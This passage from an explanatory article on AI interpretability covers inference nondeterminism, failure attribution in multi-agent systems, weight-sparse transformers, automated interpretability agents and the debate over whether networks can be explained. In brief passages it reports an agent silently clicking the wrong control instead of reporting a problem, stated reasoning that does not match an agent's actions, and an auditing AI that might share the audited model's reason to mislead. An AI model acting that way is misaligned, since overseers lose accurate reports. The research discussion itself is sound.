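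The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes. At that rate, recording 93 layers, as many as Kimi K3 has, would take about 3,000 terabytes. The engineers then trained an autoencoder and used its features to change the model's reasoning as the model wrote it. The report gives examples of this but doesn't measure how well the features describe the model.

Researchers can therefore use the same methods on a trillion-parameter model running on eight processors as on small models, provided they have 80 processors for a night and engineers who know the software well. They are as uncertain about what the features mean, and whether the model uses them, as they are for a model on a single processor.

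### Eighty answers to one question

Processors round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

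Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an example with eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

The company, an AI developer, found that the order of addition depends on the batch size, which is roughly how much work from different users the server handles together. With a large batch, each of the processor's cores can compute whole sums by itself. With a small one, some cores would be idle, so the software may divide each sum among several cores, which changes the order. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Many people had assumed that the order varies because cores finish their work at unpredictable times, but the company found that this isn't the cause. When it repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one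 processor, every result was identical.

The researchers sent Qwen3-235B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They set the model to always choose the most probable token, which removes the usual random sampling, but they still got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice.

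To fix this, they rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the job took 26 seconds with the original operations, 55 with an early version of the new ones, and 42 with a later version. The developers of SGLang have since built on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

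Like batch size, the number and type of processors can change a model's answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Splitting a model across machines can therefore affect its answers, though only through rounding. Models that write out long reasoning are especially sensitive, because a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

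This affects anyone who experiments on a model's internals. If a researcher suppresses a feature, runs the Feynman prompt again and gets a different text, that is no evidence that the feature did anything, because two runs of the unchanged model would match at most 7.8% of the time, the share of the most common answer. The researcher could use the slower, repeatable software, or run the model many times with and without the feature suppressed and compare how often each answer appears.

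Another option is to feed the model a fixed text and compare its activations or probabilities token by token. Rounding still causes small differences, but they can't grow by changing later tokens, because the text is fixed. In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding might still send a token to a different expert when two experts' scores are nearly tied. Reproducing a recorded run to the last digit requires knowing the hardware, the software version and the batch sizes as well as the weights and the text.

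### Which agent made the mistake?

A multi-agent system is usually a group of language models with different instructions and tools. In Magentic-One, for example, an Orchestrator agent plans the work and sends instructions to four others, including WebSurfer, which operates a web browser. The agents exchange messages in ordinary language.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with the help of six expert annotators. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the work. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that their collection has grown to 1,642 logs, which a language model labelled.

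*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from agents that estimate probabilities together. In one case, the agents criticised each other's estimates, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

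A developer who knows the common types of failure still has to find out what went wrong in a particular run. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. For each failure, three experts identified the "decisive error", which is the earliest step where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. This definition assumes that everything before that step stays the same and that the later steps follow from the correction.

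The experts needed 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own first labels. The best automatic method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for steps found the right one in 14.2%. Random guessing, averaged in the same way, would have scored about 21% for agents and 12% for steps. The best method for naming agents, which showed the model the whole log at once, found the right step less often than random guessing would have.

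Results improved in 2026. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a filter called DuoTrace on successful runs. The filter picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run and passes them, with the steps around them, to a language model. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without a filter. The table shows accuracy on the two halves of Who&When. In the split that Zheng's group used, logs average about 9 steps in one half and 29 in the other.

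| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| Best methods with GPT-4o, 2025 | 53% | 54% | 20% | 8% |
| DuoTrace with its best partner, August 2026 | 72% | 72% | 59% | 31% |
| Best newer models, October 2026 | 67% | 82% | 52% | 39% |

The bottom row gives the best model for each column. Its percentages for long logs are consistent with a test of only 28 logs, in which case each log is worth 3.6 points. The progress is still large, but steps remain harder to identify than agents. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the same pattern across the methods it compared.

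Failures are hard to attribute partly because the logs are incomplete. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimated that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. They built a set of 220 failures with complete logs, including the agents' instructions and inputs. With these logs, an automated investigator identified the responsible agent with an average accuracy of 65.9% and the responsible step with 30.3%. When it saw only the agents' outputs, its accuracy was 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step raised its accuracy for steps from 30.3% to 33.3%.

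### Several right answers, or none

Better logs can't always settle which steps contributed to a failure, because experts who read the same log disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept them writing code.

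In and colleagues conclude that one failure can have several valid explanations, and that language models score much better when the scoring allows for this. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that every expert was right, since some marks may be mistakes. A simple example gives a more direct reason to doubt that each failure has a single cause. Suppose an agent measures something in inches and reports "12", and the receiving agent assumes centimetres. The task would have succeeded if the sender had written "12 inches" or if the receiver had asked for the unit. Both steps meet the definition of a decisive error, and the sender gets the blame only because its step came earlier.

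Which agent gets the blame for a failure can depend on the rule used to assign it. Suppose one agent makes up a fact and a second agent, which is supposed to check facts, misses the error. Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent, provided that correcting the made-up fact would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. Both answers are useful to a developer, who may want to fix both agents.

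In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found real cases of this kind when they reviewed 29 of the Who&When failures. They considered 14 of the official labels uncertain. In nine of these cases, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistakes, and in five the problem lay in the coordination between agents. In one run of Magentic-One, the Orchestrator told WebSurfer to click a control that did not exist, and WebSurfer clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so low scores partly reflect uncertain labels.

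### What readable messages leave out

People can edit readable messages as easily as they read them, and Ma and colleagues used this to test suspected causes of failure. Their system keeps everything before the suspected step, changes an instruction or a plan at that step, and runs the agents again from there. With Magentic-One, this turned 18 to 28% of failed runs into successes, depending on the tasks, and confirmed or refuted 30 to 60% of the suspected causes. In another framework, 49% of the failed runs succeeded after the change.

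A rerun can also succeed by luck, for the same reason that one prompt can produce 80 answers. If the agents browse the web, a page may have changed between runs. If the unedited system would succeed in one rerun out of four, a single success after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it. A fair comparison needs several reruns with the edit and several without it.

A message may also misrepresent why an agent acted as it did. In the taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues, a mismatch between an agent's stated reasoning and its action accounts for 13.2% of the failures. That figure covers only mismatches visible in a log, so it misses cases where an agent's stated reason fits its action but played no part in producing it.

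Zheng and colleagues found a gap of this kind in small open models that were investigating failures. They trained linear probes on the models' activations to pick out the faulty step in a log. On short logs, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. They conclude that the model holds information about the mistake that it fails to express. However, the probe was trained on labelled examples while the model had only a prompt, so the probe may also have learned where the labels tend to fall. In a further test, the researchers strengthened the link between attention heads that seemed to locate the mistake and heads that wrote the answer, which raised the model's own score to 30.2%. This is better evidence that some of the information was there, although they also used labelled examples to choose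 the first set of heads.

The log of the Magentic-One run shows that WebSurfer clicked the wrong control, so a developer can identify that error without examining activations. The developer could try other instructions to find out why WebSurfer clicked something instead of reporting that the control was missing, but explaining the choice itself would require studying the language model behind WebSurfer.

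## Could simpler networks or AI researchers close the gap?

The language model behind an agent like WebSurfer is hard to explain partly because its training didn't reward mechanisms that people can understand. Researchers have tried training networks in ways that make them easier to understand. They have also tried leaving the explaining to AI systems, which work faster than people and can run in large numbers.

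### Networks made mostly of zeros

In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI published small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. A zero weight amounts to a missing connection, so each neuron has only a few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this design from a mixture of experts, in which hardly any weights are zero.

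They train the models with ordinary gradient descent, but after each step the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then fewer and fewer during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks. Each task was a choice between two continuations, such as closing quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they froze as many parts of the model as they could at their average activations while keeping the typical probability of the right continuation at about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the parts inside a circuit badly damaged the model's performance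 on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, which makes the matching closing mark more likely.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, because a list inside another list needs two. The model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and closes two lists if the average is high enough. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both lists. In a list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give only 0.05, and the model should wrongly close just one. Gao and colleagues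 used the circuit to predict errors on long lists, then found them in both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability. They also caused errors in the sparse model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment. These predictions are better evidence of understanding than a simple diagram, because they concern inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit.

The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even the bracket circuit is hard to isolate. Its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

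### The price of readability

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's few nonzero weights are scattered among zeros. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the difference, but they think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to match the leading models.

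In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but also makes predictions worse. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights improves both, because training has more places to put the same number of connections. But the researchers could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Kimi K3 uses thousands of times that many parameters for each token.

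Gao and colleagues suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and looking for mechanisms that larger models share. At the present ratio, a sparse GPT-3 would need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one.

They have also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. Like a transcoder, the sparse model might still reach the same answers as the dense one by different steps. The bridges reduce this risk because training also requires correct predictions from runs that start in one model and finish in the other.

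Another possibility is to look for a sparse network hidden inside a dense one. In the pentagon network, concept 1 raises the reading for concept 2 by 0.31, although the two are unrelated. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread call such links "interference weights" and hope that removing them would leave only the useful connections.

Limiting activations may be more efficient than limiting weights. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), only the most active neurons in a layer pass on a signal. Nearly all of these neurons have one clear meaning, and moderately wider layers recover most of the lost performance. The researchers intend the model mainly for testing interpretability methods.

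None of these networks does anything as complicated as pursuing a plan. When Leo Gao (2025) announced the sparse models online, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, even on optimistic assumptions, and think people may need AI systems to understand them.

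### Agents that propose, test and revise

An AI agent that explains part of a network works in a loop:

1. It collects passages in which the part is active or makes a difference.
2. It proposes a description, such as "text about Colorado".
3. It uses the description to predict what will happen on new text, or after a change to the network, and runs the network to check.
4. If a prediction fails, it revises the description. A neuron that also fires on a storm in Kansas might become "Colorado, or tornadoes".

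The third step separates an explanation from a guess, but it can fail when the agent makes many guesses. If each wrong description has a 1% chance of passing a noisy test, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 will pass. The agent therefore needs a final test on text it did not use to choose the description.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how much this matters. Their system, meant to explain single weights, skips the revising and has a language model write 100 candidate descriptions, each a short program that picks out certain tokens.

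To score a candidate, the system removes the weight and measures how much worse the network's predictions get. It then restores the weight only on the tokens that the description picks out, which should repair at least 75% of the damage. Restoring it only on the other tokens should repair at most 25%. The description may cover no more than half the text, because a description that covered every token would repair all of the damage.

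The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a description that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write it | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

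Sparse training helps. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that do the most damage when removed passed the strictest test. The table also shows that a lenient test can be misleading. For Pythia, the success rate on the original text was 30 times the rate on the strictest test. But a weight that fails may still have a clear role that takes more than one short description to explain. The descriptions that pass also explain only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

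The cost of this approach depends on what the agents describe. Scoring 100 candidates for each weight takes about 200 extra runs through the text, which is practical for a model with tens of thousands of nonzero weights. If each description cost one cent, describing the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 would cost $28 billion, while describing the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would cost about $3,000.

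Failed attempts raise the cost of each reliable explanation. If each attempt cost one cent, a reliable description would cost about 7 cents in OpenAI's sparse model and $2.50 in Pythia. An agent's price is therefore a poor guide to the cost of reliable explanations. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, mentions a research agent that costs $1,000 a month, but the value of such an agent depends on how many of its findings hold up when checked.

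### An explanation that nobody has read

If agents accurately described each of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma needs for one token, and how those neurons interact, no person would read the whole description. Whether anyone would then understand the network depends on what people could do with the description.

People could at least check an explanation without reading all of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, and that these explanations should be falsifiable. If a person tested 300 randomly chosen lines of an explanation and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its lines were wrong. In an explanation of about 300,000 lines, nearly 3,000 could still be wrong, and an important line might be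 among them.

People could also ask the agent questions. An auditor might ask whether any part of the network depends on the user's employer, and get back a short answer with three experiments to repeat. If the experiments work, and the answer lets the auditor predict how the model will treat new users, the auditor understands that aspect of the model in practice, just as a scientist can understand a result without reading every measurement. But if the agent only says that the model is safe and attaches 286,000 lines of evidence, the auditor has to trust the agent.

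That trust would be hard to justify if the agent were a copy of the model it was examining, because both could have the same blind spot or the same reason to mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from a partial or incorrect explanation among the risks of interpretability research.

In June 2026, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned that AI was advancing faster than people's understanding of how it works. Among their reasons, TechRadar reports, were that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and that they are getting better at modelling people's fears, uncertainties and need to belong while people's understanding of AI falls behind. The code that trains a large model is the one part of it that people understand well. If an AI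 system wrote that code, people might have to work out its design too.

### Why both approaches might fail

The most general objection comes from Stephen Wolfram, who developed the idea of computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if running it step by step is about the fastest way to find out what it will do. Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that machine learning is fundamentally connected to irreducibility. On his account, training samples from an enormous range of complicated processes until it finds one that happens to do the job, rather than assembling a mechanism from well-designed parts. Nothing in this search favours a process that people can describe.

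If he is right, neither approach is sure to help. Very simple rules can be irreducible, so a network with few connections could be too. In such cases, a more intelligent researcher would be no better off, because there would be no shortcut to find.

However, a process can look irreducible without being so. The population rule "replace x by 4x(1 − x)" produces values that seem to jump about at random, but there is a formula for the value after n steps:

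xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ), where θ = arcsin(√x₀)

With a starting value of 0.51, the formula gives about 0.53 for the tenth step without calculating the nine before it. Broad predictions can also be possible even when the details are irreducible, as with the temperature of a gas. And for a single prompt, running the network is quick anyway. The argument is more worrying for an agent that works for weeks in the outside world, because letting it act may be the only sure way to learn what it will do. The argument gives a reason to expect that some of what networks do has no short explanation, but it doesn't identify which behaviours those are.

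In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that years of work on mechanistic interpretability have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the research rests on a mistaken assumption. In their view, complex systems resist compression, so there may be no account of a large model that is both faithful and short enough for a person to grasp. The compression required is daunting, since Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, over a million times as much as the text of a long book.

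Like Lillicrap and Kording's argument, this is a stronger objection to explaining a whole model than to answering one question about it. Saying that the research has provided no insight is also too harsh, since the bracket circuit led to correct predictions. But the successes so far concern small models or narrow behaviours, and Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

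Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is pessimistic too. In an October 2024 talk quoted by Xataka, he doubted for fundamental reasons that people would ever be able to interpret what happens inside neural networks, though he expected some interesting clues. He does not explain those reasons in the quoted remark. He has not dismissed the research, and was a senior adviser on the survey by Barez and colleagues.

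Bengio puts more hope in AI that reaches its answers through a process people can divide into interpretable parts. People could then read the steps between the parts, as they can read messages between agents. But if each part were still a large neural network, people would still have the problem of understanding each network, and they would need evidence that the readable steps determined the answer.

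### A scan instead of a full explanation

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for optimism in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years researchers will have something like an MRI scan for AI, able to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He also set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

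He based this on recent progress in finding features and circuits, but admitted that much was still missing. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. His main fear was that AI would advance too fast for the research to be ready in time.

The scan Amodei describes would be very likely to find a wide range of faults in a model, such as a tendency to deceive. It would not completely reveal the model's inner workings, though he sometimes writes of doing that. A hospital scan can likewise find a tumour without explaining how the brain produces speech. Amodei could therefore win his bet even if Bengio is right that nobody will ever fully interpret a network.

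Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* adds that biologists have learned a lot about living things from imperfect measurements, while AI researchers can record everything in a network and repeat any experiment. It also estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worked on interpretability full-time, so a lot of the easier work may remain undone. The comparison with biology is fair, although Goodfire sells interpretability and complete access to a network doesn't make every search feasible.

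Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a more pragmatic position in 2025 and now aims for partial understanding that it can test on useful tasks. AI Frontiers reports that the team had already made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. Barez and colleagues treat this pragmatic work as a distinct approach, built around proxy tasks, and contrast it with "ambitious" research that seeks a complete account.

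A proxy task, such as finding the behaviours hidden in the AuditBench models, is a measurable stand-in for what people really want. Steering the models towards honesty failed this test, because the investigator did better with ordinary chat. The test is hard to pass with explanations that merely look convincing. But because it is only a stand-in, a tool may work on tendencies that researchers planted and miss those that arise by themselves.

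### Disagreements about facts and about standards

Some of these people disagree about what networks are like. Hendrycks and Hiscott differ from Goodfire, for example, on whether they expect deception in a large model to have a mechanism that someone can describe briefly. Two other questions of fact are whether sparse models use the same mechanisms as dense ones and whether agents can produce reliable explanations faster than developers produce new models. Horvitz and West's warning and Amodei's race both depend on the answer to the last question.

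Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results. Suppose a future scan found 95 of every 100 dangerous tendencies. A pragmatic researcher would call that a great success, and it would meet Amodei's goal of detecting most problems. Someone who wanted proof that a model was safe would object that the scan missed five. No experiment can show which is right, because they are asking for different things. A company might accept that detection rate for a model that translates menus but not for one that runs a power grid.
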